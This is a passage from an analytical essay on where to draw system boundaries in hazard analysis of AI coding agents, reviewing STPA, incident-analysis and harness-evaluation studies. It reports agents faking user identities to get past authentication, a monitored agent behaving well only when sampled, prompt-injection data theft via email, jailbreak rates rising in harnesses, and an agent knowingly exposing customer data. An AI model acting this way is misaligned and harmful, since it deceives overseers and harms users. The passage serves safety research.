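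Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by asking what each person affected would value, then treating the opposite as a loss. To protect privacy, they required that notifications contain no private information without the user's permission. They turned this into a rule that software can check: an email must exclude data that is private to anyone but its recipient. Their scheme blocks some sequences of tool calls, requires others, allows safe ones and asks the user about the rest. A program then searched every possible run up to a fixed length, and quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them. That guarantee covers three tools and depends on someone having labelled the private data correctly.

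Older analyses set a slightly wider boundary that included a user. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) examined a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders. The analysis covered the language model, the software that searches the orders for relevant passages, the outside interfaces and the person overseeing the answers. It identified 17 unsafe control actions. Only four belonged to the language model, such as giving a false answer or disclosing information that it should withhold. Others included retrieving irrelevant records and letting unauthorised people in. The proportion partly reflects how finely Schulker divided the rest of the system. Schulker also compared the list with existing ways of measuring language models and, more tellingly, found no help in the research literature for measuring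 cyber and information security risks.

*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025), which builds on Schulker's work at MITRE, reduces the hazards of systems that look up documents before answering to six scenarios. It then lists the tests that could examine each scenario, from benchmarks of the bare model to trials with users. Tests of the model contribute to three of the six, including the one in which a malicious user obtains malicious content. Only trials of the whole system are listed for two others, one in which the user cannot correct a bad answer and one in which the user relies on the system too much or too little. This supports including more than the model in the analysis, but it is also a reason not to draw the boundary at the agent, because those two scenarios depend on the user.

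Neither of these systems acts by itself, so they are weaker evidence about agents than the calendar example. Bellay and colleagues do write about agents, but their paper offers ideas without a worked analysis. They contrast the "person approach" to human error, which is to blame and retrain the individual, with the "system approach", which is to also change the surroundings so that inevitable mistakes do less damage. They argue that AI researchers have mostly followed the person approach, by training models. They then match 12 known causes of human error to causes in agents. Fatigue, for instance, corresponds to a task that needs more context than the agent can process. They also mention a tool labelled "deliver pizza" that fires a cannon. Better judgement in the model would not help an agent that sees only the label, but an accurate tool specification would.

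Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, used a wargame about drones guarding a base to test how much such an analysis misses. Their diagram linked a human operator, an AI agent, a tool server, an image-recognition model and the flight controls. A blue team used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks and choose defences, and a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system designed attacks. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11 of the red team's 21 attacks, and 10 succeeded at least partly. In one successful attack, intruders created ambiguous signals, and the drone left its route to investigate them, as it was designed to do. So even with the tools and controls on the diagram, an analysis can miss about half of the attacks a determined opponent devises. This figure comes from deliberate attacks and may not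 apply to accidents.

### Sorting the causes of an incident

The same boundary matters when investigators trace harm to its causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort these causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses, such as its training data, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. System and contextual factors bring about the third group, cognitive errors, which are visible failures in what the agent did.

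Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. In their example, a coding assistant adding Stripe payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to grasp that subscriptions need recurring bills, build its own card form when a safer one exists, or leave out error handling. Investigators can use the categories to form hypotheses and then check them against logs, without assuming that agents think like people.

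If the example agent deleted the production database, its context might not have identified the database, and the agent might have misunderstood which copy it was using. The unneeded credential would be a contextual factor, because Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access under context. Their "system" contains the scaffolding but not the tools, whereas the agent boundary puts harness, tools and credentials on the same side.

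Ezell and colleagues admit that the line between system and context "can sometimes blur". Their example is a reward function, which scores an agent's behaviour in training. It is part of the system, but it also expresses the goal of a task. They advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a fix, or to use both. This is close to the rule of control, and it likewise means that two firms may classify the same cause differently. The software company may treat a tool as part of the system because it can remove it, while a model developer may see the same tool as part of the customer's circumstances.

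Investigators can apply the framework only if they have information about the agent's internal workings. Ezell and colleagues tried it on EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. They could tell from public information that the scaffolding had not filtered the email's hidden instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken those instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. They would have needed the activity logs and the model's reasoning traces to find out.

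### Too many agents to analyse

One objection to the agent boundary is that there are too many agents. If a harness offers 20 optional tools, customers can combine them in 2^20 ways, or more than a million, before counting different models and prompts. Analysing even one agent can produce too many requirements to manage. Hong and colleagues ran an automated STPA tool on an assistant for medical records and got 5,138 candidate requirements, so they had to take a small sample. A model developer, by contrast, has one set of weights to examine for each release.

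The number of combinations overstates the work. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) finds that design choices about subagents, tools and safety recur in recognisable combinations. Some results also carry over from one design to another. In the drone wargame, the two teams named the same four losses and most of the same hazards, although the red team did not know how the blue team had built its system. Analysts may therefore be able to reuse a list of hazards and repeat only the search for causes. (How far a change of harness alters the danger is a question for experiments.)

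A more general reply is to analyse limits that many agents share. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" that includes the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may deal with, how independently it may act and the safety properties that must hold in every run. The analyst looks for hazards assuming that the model may send any permitted command at any time. The result should hold for any model and any selection of tools within the envelope.

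There is a catch, which follows from the four types of unsafe control action. Taking a tool away prevents the agent from giving harmful commands with it, but can also prevent a command that safety requires. An agent without the tool for saving copies has fewer permissions and is more dangerous. Let Π be the set of actions that the analyst examined, R the actions that the safety argument relies on, and A the actions available in a particular configuration. The analysis covers that configuration only if

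R ⊆ A ⊆ Π

So the envelope needs a minimum as well as a maximum. Since the analyst has assumed that the model may fail to send a command, the harness should carry out the actions in R automatically.

Envelopes work best for agents with narrow jobs. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, but five of the 25 for single-domain agents did. In three domain-specific cases, they judged that ordinary software could enforce 74 per cent of the requirements, nearly all of them with simple checks. Doshi and colleagues also recommend narrow agents, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general one.

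Hong and colleagues count coding agents that work through the command line as general-purpose. This complicates the example, because the agent's shell is a single tool that can run almost any program. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an agent should take irreversible actions, such as dropping a database, only with human authorisation or a verifiable way to reverse them. To apply this to the shell, the harness would have to recognise every command that deletes something, including a deletion hidden in a script. Limiting the agent's credential is more reliable. If the hosting firm issues one that cannot delete production data, the deletion will fail however the agent words the command.

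### Agents that change while they run

Agents may also acquire tools and memories, and start other agents (subagents) to do part of a task. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe five levels of agency. At the lowest level, the control rules are fixed. At the highest, the agent builds new control structures and objectives as it runs, so the analyst's diagram may be out of date before the task ends.

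*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) raises a related objection to Doshi and colleagues' approach, which requires someone to list the hazards at design time. It proposes checking each action against policies and the live state of the system just before execution. This works better when the agent changes, but whoever writes the policies still needs some idea of the hazards.

Checking actions one at a time also has a weakness, because a high blocking rate is poor evidence that an agent is safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a case in which enforcement software stopped up to 94 per cent of individually unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Models invented user identities to get past authentication, or found another unsafe route after the software blocked the first. The remaining tasks did not necessarily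 end in harm, since a task that an agent safely abandons also counts as a failure.

The envelope can stay the same through some changes during a run. New memories change the model's information about the database without changing what its credential allows it to do. Subagents are harder to account for because they can combine their permissions. Suppose one subagent can read a settings file that contains a production credential but cannot run commands, while another can run commands but has no such credential. Neither can delete the database alone, but the second can if the first passes it the credential. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore defines the domain of a multi-agent system as the domains of all its agents plus the channel between them, including transfers of credentials.

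That document also calls for an agent to recognise when it has left its assessed domain, and then to halt, refuse or ask for help. This relies on the model's judgement when it is least certain, in an unfamiliar situation. For the coding agent, the company would do better to keep the credential out of any file the agent can read. Agent-level analysis can reveal that fix, but not why a programmer left the credential there or why nobody noticed.

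## The case for analysing the whole deployment, including people and organisations

A programmer may have left a production credential in a file the agent could read because a deadline was near and the company had no rule about where credentials belong. The reviewer who used to check for exposed credentials may have changed jobs. An analyst who studies only the harness will not find these causes. To find them before an accident, the analyst has to include the programmer, the reviewer, their managers and the company's procedures inside the system boundary.

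### Accidents as a loss of control

The theoretical case for including people and organisations comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents behind STPA. Leveson introduced STAMP in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* in 2004. Most earlier theories explain an accident as a chain of events, usually involving a broken part or a human error. In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, such as a reactor's pressure limit, and accidents happen when the controls meant to enforce them are inadequate. The inadequate control can be at any level, from a valve to a law.

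Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system interact in their surroundings. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability, the probability that it does what its specification requires, by looking at the valve alone. But the same valve can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another, so judging its safety requires knowing about the plant.

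A system can therefore be unsafe even when every part meets its specification, as the Mars Polar Lander was. Fillingham, a co-author of the study by Carlucci and colleagues, applies this to AI agents, where the model, tools, permission system and human oversight may all work as designed and still produce an unsafe outcome together. Suppose the software company's procedure requires a colleague to read every code change. The reviewer does so, but the agent deletes a database table by running a command, which nobody reads. Retraining the reviewer would not help, because the procedure covers only code changes.

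STAMP treats managers as controllers too. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes them in terms of responsibility, authority (the commands they can give) and accountability (which depends partly on feedback). An analyst can therefore apply the same STPA questions to a manager as to a computer, such as which command would cause a hazard if withheld. In Leveson's analysis of a 2014 chemical plant explosion, the control structure extends up to government oversight. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has separate chapters on organisational analysis and safety management.

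Leveson also gives a practical reason for including organisations in the analysis. The events just before a loss are usually specific to one accident, whereas production pressure or careless handling of changes can contribute to many. This resembles the argument for studying a model's weights, which is that a flaw in them affects every product built on them. A flaw in a company's procedures affects every agent the company runs, even if the agents are built on different models.

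### A coding agent inside an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues applied these ideas to a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They studied a generic company reconstructed from current law and from developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and reports on new models. They assumed that the company already monitored agents automatically, required human review before code was merged and human approval for unusual commands, and ran at least some agents in restricted environments. They then looked for ways the company could lose control despite these safeguards. They define losing control as staff no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

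In the study, the system boundary is the edge of the company. This fits the rule of control unusually well because one firm trains the model, sets the permissions and employs the reviewers. In the software company example, four firms share the equivalent jobs, so the study is the easiest case for the deployment boundary.

The study considers six losses, all to the developer: intellectual property, integrity in its ethical standards or safety policies, reputation, revenue or shareholder value, legal compliance, and human control over its infrastructure or code. It focuses on intellectual property and human control, and notes that control can be lost gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

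The study lists eight hazards. The right-hand column below gives what an analyst would have to include in the system to find each one.

| Hazard | What the system has to include |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | The agent and its task |
| The company uses the AI's output without effective independent checks | Reviewers and the procedure for merging code |
| Only automated filters decide what monitoring data a person sees | The monitoring pipeline and the people it informs |
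| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities or autonomy | The safeguards and whoever maintains them |
| The AI works on a problem beyond what the company has validated it for | The person who assigns the work |
| The AI works faster than overseers can detect and stop a problem | Monitors, the safety team and their decision process |
| The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it | The teams that maintain them |
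| Other systems depend on the AI in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown | The company's infrastructure |

Only the hazard of excess permissions falls clearly within the agent boundary. Most of the others involve a mismatch between the agent and something around it, so a better model would not necessarily remove them. A more capable model could even create a mismatch between the agent and its safeguards.

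Carlucci and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis to examine how developers govern such agents. The method checks an early description of a system for missing controllers, commands and feedback. Developers do not publish a suitable description, so the researchers compiled one from public sources. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in this description, which contained 15 controllers and 21 control relationships.

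Several gaps concern who is responsible for what. The sources name nobody to maintain the policy on what the model may access, assess catastrophic risk from internal use, pause or restrict the model, or report incidents to the regulator. They describe safeguards such as lists of permitted commands, but not who keeps those lists up to date. They also give a senior officer the power to allow temporary deployment before a full audit, but name nobody with a matching power to scale deployment back.

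These are gaps in documents. The paper acknowledges that a company may have an owner for each of these jobs and not have disclosed it. The count of 50 is therefore a better measure of what an outsider can verify than of how likely an accident is.

### Stopping the agent too late

In one scenario from the STPA part of the study, the safety team makes the right decision to shut down a running agent, but the agent still does harm because it produces dangerous output before the command arrives. This delay can happen without any component failing, for example because the decision procedure takes too long or a warning sits in a queue.

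The timing can be written as a simple condition. Let d be the time from a harmful action until a person sees the warning, a the time that person needs to decide, s the time the shutdown takes, and h the time until the harm is irreversible. Shutdown prevents the harm only if

d + a + s < h

In one source cited by Carlucci and colleagues, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent may delete a database in seconds, so the team could not plausibly become fast enough to stop it. Carlucci and colleagues instead require the system to slow the agent down, or hold its outputs, whenever it acts faster than its overseers can respond. An engineer could build this into the harness, but would need to know how fast the overseers work to see why it was necessary.

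### How ordinary work erodes safeguards

For slower changes, the authors turned to the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). It represents a system as linked activities and examines what happens when several of them vary at once, each within its acceptable range. Their model has four main activities: a developer using the agent, the agent writing and running code, the company merging that code, and the monitoring of the agent. Infrastructure and policy-setting form the background. The analysis produced four patterns:

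- Safeguards weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while the review rules stay the same as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all respond to the same pressure to get work done.
- A new model arrives overnight, and the monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- The agent's own code becomes the standard. As its tests and documentation fill the repository, reviewers increasingly judge its new work against its earlier work, including any systematic mistakes.
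- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code. They then tend to confirm what the agent meant to do instead of forming their own view, even when they are careful and have plenty of time.

When safeguards weaken together, more dangerous changes can get past all of them. Suppose review and monitoring each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes. Both will miss 1 per cent of such changes if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones. A company that checked each safeguard separately would find a 10 per cent miss rate for each in either case.

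The patterns remain hypotheses. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but the authors had only documents describing how it is supposed to be done. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. The authors did discard two patterns, which is some reassurance that they did not accept everything the method suggested. One, about leaking data through side effects, was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed, and the other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

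### Other studies that include people

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) also drew the boundary around an AI company, with the internet outside it, to analyse how an agent might leak the company's secrets.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, analyses a much smaller system, a single control loop in which people oversee a process that contains an AI. It leaves out management, regulation and interactions among several AIs. Its example is an intelligence agency whose agent reads suspects' messages and flags bomb plots, while overseers check a sample of the conversations. In one scenario, the agent predicts which conversations they will sample and behaves well only in those. In another, an update that would catch new code words arrives late, possibly because of an approval process. An analyst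 using this boundary can record the delay, but the analysis excludes the managers who could explain or shorten it.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader approach. It extends a 2023 framework by Weidinger and colleagues, who argued that evaluating an AI system's technical parts alone cannot establish its safety. The framework has three layers: what the system can do, how people interact with it, and its wider effects on organisations and society. La Malfa and colleagues added the parts of an agent system and the ways they interact with workers. They then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks.

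When the categories are added up by layer, about 47 per cent of the scenarios fall under human interaction, 37 per cent under technical capability and 16 per cent under wider effects. In 1,420 scenarios, workers gradually lose the ability to check the agent's output or the habit of doing so. This would matter for the example agent because its reviewer is one of its main safeguards.

These shares are weak evidence of how often such things happen, because the prompt told the model to consider all three layers. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of samples from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average, but a plausible scenario may still be rare. The model also missed some kinds of risk. After adding 222 real workplace incidents and 11 documented failures to their collection, La Malfa and colleagues needed a category, geopolitical and security risks, that no generated scenario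 had required.

### Whose losses count

The chat-monitoring study analyses a smaller system than Carlucci and colleagues do, but it considers a wider range of people who could be harmed. The loss it tries to prevent is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, which would harm the public. How far the system extends is therefore a separate choice from whose losses count.

The Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich examined the second choice in his work on planning in the 1980s. His approach, boundary critique, holds that any assessment of a plan depends on earlier judgements about which facts and whose interests are relevant. Technical expertise cannot settle those judgements, because experts can begin their calculations only after someone has made them. Ulrich proposed 12 questions to expose these judgements, each asked about both what is the case and what ought to be. They cover whose interests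 a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts, and who speaks for affected people who have no part in it.

The last of these poses a problem for Carlucci and colleagues, who defined losses from the point of view of developers and company executives and concede that this "appears to understate the stakes". They class loss of life, or of human control over critical infrastructure, as a loss for society, a higher-level stakeholder. They left such losses out because mixing the two levels would blur the system boundary and make the analysis too diffuse to yield actionable requirements.

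The worry about blurring is unconvincing, since in STPA only the hazards have to be inside the boundary. The worry about diffuseness is stronger, because a long list of social harms could bring in hazards that the developer cannot control. But some social losses can result from hazards the study already lists, such as excessive permissions, which could let an agent leak dangerous technology.

Leaving society out can still affect which safeguards a company chooses. Suppose that a safeguard costs c and prevents an accident of probability p, which would cost the firm F and everyone else S. A firm that counts only its own losses will buy the safeguard if pF > c. Counting everyone's losses, it is worth buying if p(F + S) > c. Whenever

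pF < c < p(F + S)

the firm will reject a safeguard that is worth its cost overall. Laws and bad publicity turn part of S into F, and the study's list does include legal compliance and reputation, but some harm to others will never reach the firm's accounts. Carlucci and colleagues avoid the problem in their own paper by not ranking their hazards. They leave that to whoever applies the methods inside a particular developer, and that person would have to decide whether society's losses count.

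### Where to stop, and whether analysts would agree

Critics of the deployment boundary can use Leveson's own argument against event chains, that their starting point is arbitrary. Before an airliner crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot typed R instead of ROZO into the navigation computer and selected the wrong radio beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations for the error, from a crew that skipped a check to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Any of them would logically account for it, and choosing one may reveal more about the investigator than about the accident. Deciding where a control structure ends at the top is similarly arbitrary, because above the reviewer are a manager, a board, a regulator and a legislature.

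The usual reply is the rule of control. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, quotes this rule after calling the system boundary an "arbitrary construct". Each analyst can use the rule to decide where to draw the boundary, although a regulator will draw it further out than a company. The objection is strong against anyone who says a deployment has one correct boundary, but weaker against a company that only wants to find hazards it can fix.

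Two teams that agree on the boundary might still draw different diagrams inside it. Carlucci and colleagues accept this, and their own diagrams vary widely with the level of detail. Their STPA diagram of the company has three controllers, while their governance analysis has 15. They reply that qualitative methods normally involve such judgements, and make them open to inspection without eliminating them. Readers can therefore retrace the analysis, but this does not show that a second team would reach the same findings. In the drone wargame, two teams named the same losses and most of the same hazards, which is encouraging, though that system was smaller than a company.

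If the company wants a list of problems to investigate, this variation is useful because a second team can add problems the first did not find. But it weakens the case if the company is using the results to show that no serious hazard remains.

### Data and labour

Carlucci and colleagues expected to find too little public information to apply their methods, but they found enough to build a plausible model. They could not determine from it whether safeguards were weakening, or by how much. They suggest that developers publish aggregated figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. Useful figures would include the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the volume of agent-written changes per reviewer.

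This problem mainly affects outsiders. A company analysing its own deployment can look up how long its reviewers take and which credentials are still active. The software company in the example would lack data held by the hosting firm and the model developer.

Labour is harder to assess because few studies report it. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months, or five person-months if they worked half-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and according to Google, finding them sooner would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be a good result for the time spent, although it is easier to say what would have prevented an incident after it has happened.

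The work grows quickly with the size of the diagram. The three controllers in Carlucci and colleagues' STPA had seven control actions, which led to about 250 loss scenarios, roughly 36 per action. At that rate, the 21 relationships in their governance analysis would produce about 750. The researchers had a language model write the scenarios and a second instance group them into about 30 types. This saves writing time, but someone still has to check the results, and the researchers warn that a model's suggestions can skew which scenarios analysts consider. A company can also limit the work by starting with its worst potential losses, as Mylius recommends.

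It is uncertain whether the extra work finds more than older methods would. Leveson says very few scientific studies compare STPA with HAZOP, a widely used method in which a team looks for ways a process could deviate from its intended operation. Many of the published comparisons set experienced HAZOP teams against beginners at STPA. Leveson considers a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant the best. Two expert teams, one using each method, analysed the same unit for removing carbon dioxide without knowing that it had later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve in certain conditions, a flaw that contributed to the fire. Both methods found problems such as blocked valves, and the researchers thought the results differed mainly in what HAZOP had not adequately considered.

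Even a list of 436 actions can omit the item that matters. But the person who judged this the best comparison invented STPA. The study is also a test of method, and both teams studied the same unit, so it cannot show how much an analyst gains by adding managers and procedures to the system.

### The deployment boundary applied to the coding agent

When the boundary includes the whole deployment, the hazard for the example agent is that a single command can reach every copy of the production data. The analyst can trace this hazard from the database up to the people whose decisions allow it.

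The hosting firm might store its backups in the same place as the database, so that deleting one deletes the other. The software company's screen shows a successful backup every night, so its staff believe they can restore the data. In STPA terms, their process model is wrong, although the backup software is working as designed. Nobody gives the command to test a restoration after deleting the original. Each firm may assume that the other has done so, a cause that Carlucci and colleagues list as diffusion of responsibility. The software company cannot redesign the hosting firm's storage, but it can pay another provider to keep a copy, under a credential that no agent holds.

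The agent can reach the database because of a permission it no longer needs. Suppose a programmer gave it a deletion credential in March to move some old records, and the credential still works in September. Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios suggest several reasons why nobody removed it. The screens that staff normally use may not show what the agent is allowed to do. Removing access also takes time, might break something, and earns little thanks. Even if the company changes its policy, a stored copy of the old credential may still work. So the company needs an expiry date on each credential and a named person responsible for the list of credentials, who should try the old credential after revoking it to check that it fails.

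The last safeguard is the programmer, whom the harness asks to approve unusual commands. Carlucci and colleagues describe how approvals can become reflexive when a developer is absorbed in the work, the agent is fast, and reading each request seems more trouble than the risk warrants. The rarity of dangerous requests encourages this. If the agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the programmer will see a dangerous one about once every 100 working days. Telling programmers to concentrate is unlikely to help much. The company could let routine commands through without asking and require a second person to approve any deletion in production, but this would depend on the harness to recognise deletions, which it does unreliably. A manager could also check how quickly programmers approve requests, since someone who approves a command within a second or two probably hasn't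 read it.

With all three weaknesses on one diagram, the analyst can see that each seems acceptable because people are relying on other safeguards that have also been weakened. The programmer approves commands quickly because there are backups. The company leaves old credentials active because a programmer approves each unusual command, and it does not pay for a separate backup because it believes the agent cannot delete production data unsupervised. The company should probably add the separate backup first, because it would still protect the data if the credential were live and the programmer had stopped reading the commands.

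## Does the hazard stay the same when the harness changes?

Suppose the model developer finds in testing that its model rarely runs destructive commands. The software company will run the same weights in a different harness, with other instructions and tools. If the rate stays about the same there, the company can rely on the developer's result, and an analysis of the model alone covers much of the danger. If the rate changes a lot, someone has to test each agent. Researchers can test this directly by keeping the weights fixed and changing the harness.

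Let r(M, H) be the rate at which model M does harm in harness H. It can be split into four terms:

r(M, H) = overall average + effect of M + effect of H + effect of the combination

If the last term is always zero, each harness shifts every model by the same amount, and a developer could measure that shift once and add it to its own results. If the last term is large, nobody can predict how an agent will behave from separate results for its model and its harness.

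### Three scaffolds and 60,112 answers

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models standard safety questions, first directly and then through three scaffolds. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones. In the ReAct scaffold, the model could alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised each answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split a question into parts, answered them separately and combined the answers.

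Among the 60,112 scored answers, 75.9 per cent of the direct ones were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin Gringras set in advance for calling two rates equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14.

The type of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent. This understates the importance of scaffolds. Each answer is either safe or unsafe, so if a share p are safe, the variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.19 here. The variance among the four average rates is about 0.0009, less than half a per cent of that, even though one scaffold produces an extra unsafe answer in every 14. A developer that looked only at the share of variance could dismiss a change it would want to fix.

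The effects also differed between models in ways the averages don't show. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent. Those changes are 35.6 points apart and nearly cancel out when averaged.

### How much of the change comes from the answer format

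Some of the map-reduce loss comes from the benchmarks' question format. Three of the four are multiple choice, and when the model split a question into parts, the parts usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 of these runs and found signs of the options in 75 of the original inputs, but in at most five of the inputs at any one step where the model answered a part. The model saw the options again only when it combined its answers.

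To measure the effect of format alone, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the safety questions, the open-ended scores were about 5 to 20 points higher. For example, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

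A more direct test put the answer options back into every step. On 200 bias and truthfulness questions, this reversed 40 to 91 per cent of the decline for four models but none of it for Llama 4. The added text also told the model to consider the options, so the improvement may not be due to the options alone. Still, much of the measured decline probably came from turning one kind of test into another rather than from the model becoming less safe in general.

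Even if the loss is an artefact, it matters to an analyst of agents. A harness that drops answer options can also drop the line that names the production database, which would do more harm than lowering a score.

Gringras also ran an experiment to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the number of model calls. Every version of a scaffold made the same four calls, and only the wording of the review instructions changed. Mild wording changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than four points for every model. Telling the model to look aggressively for bias lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models increasingly replied that the answer could not be determined, even when the passage contained it. Similarly forceful wording about misconceptions raised scores on the truthfulness questions for all six models, by up to 18.7 points. The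 instructions therefore mattered more than the number of calls, at least for these questions.

However, none of these models could do any damage. The ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's text, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had the relevant records. The study is good evidence about how scaffolds change answers, but weak evidence about an agent that can run commands.

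### Agents built for scientific research

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then in each of five existing harnesses for scientific work. Some requests were direct. Others came from an adaptive attack, a program that rewrites a request based on the model's earlier replies. The researchers counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of three attempts produced a harmful answer.

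| Model | Direct, no harness | Direct, five harnesses | Adaptive attack, no harness | Adaptive attack, five harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

For GPT-5.2, three of the harnesses raised the success rate of direct requests from 2 per cent to 20, 24 and 72 per cent. In the other two it was 2 and 4 per cent, so putting a model into a science harness does not always make it more compliant. For GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, the success rate of direct requests hardly changed in any harness, but the adaptive attack's success rate rose from 2 per cent to between 8 and 30 per cent. A developer who had tested only direct requests could have wrongly concluded that GPT-6-Luna would keep refusing in any of the five harnesses.

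The harnesses that made a model more compliant did not always make it more competent. DrugAgent, the harness that raised GPT-5.2's compliance to 72 per cent, lowered the model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 62 to 28 per cent. Another harness, STELLA, raised accuracy to 76 per cent but left compliance with direct requests at 2 per cent. So the developer cannot tell from a change in the model's ability whether its refusals have weakened.

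With 50 requests, each one is worth two percentage points, and Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination. Small differences could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's increase from one successful request to 30 in two harnesses is unlikely to be. The judges were all instances of GPT-5.5, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct, so the rates measure how readily the models complied more than how much damage their answers could do.

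### Coding agents and real actions

The evidence closest to the example comes from *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models in up to five coding harnesses. Each of its 212 tasks contained a trap, such as a request or a file that would lead a careless agent to delete protected data or leak a password. Programs checked the files, databases and logs for actual harm. Each task had a harmless version, and the researchers counted a task only if the agent completed the harmless version in all four attempts, so that an agent couldn't look safe just because it was unable to do the task.

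GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4 per cent of the tasks in a simple harness called Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0 per cent in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 96.2 per cent of the harmless twins in both. But the three harnesses tested with all 11 models had similar average harm rates of 57, 54 and 55 per cent. The combination of model and harness again had a far larger effect than the harness had on average.

GLM-5.3 was an exception. For the other ten models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 6 to 15 points. Differences between models were usually much larger. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, for instance, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 lowered the rate from 52.8 to 20.9 per cent. This supports the developer who works on the weights. But the software company has to test its own combination of model and harness to know whether it behaves like the other ten models or like GLM-5.3.

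Feng and colleagues found a likely reason for some of the harm in Codex. Its standing instructions tell the model to keep going until it has solved the problem, while Mini-SWE-agent's do not. In one run, the model Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then reasoned that the harness's rules on approval and working autonomously did not allow it to ask, and made the change. In another run with the same instructions, Kimi-K3 decided that they did not override its judgement about safety, and stopped. The instructions may therefore make the harmful choice more likely without guaranteeing it.

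Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, and Claude Code skipped its permission checks. Because these settings were permissive, the results show how harnesses change what a model tries to do, but not how well a harness can stop the model.

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested four models in a simulated bank, changing parts of the harness while keeping the tools the same. Each model handled 156 customer cases in five harnesses, and Huyut scored its actions. The average share of correct cases varied by 4.8 percentage points between harnesses, but by 11.5 points for one model and 1.9 for another. The evidence that the harness's effect depends on the model fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Adding a second copy of the model to review every action reduced rule violations from 9.6 to 6.4 per cent. It did not help with the deadline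 for withdrawing from a loan, where 66.7 per cent of cases were correct with or without the reviewer. Huyut suggests that both copies miscounted the days in the same way.

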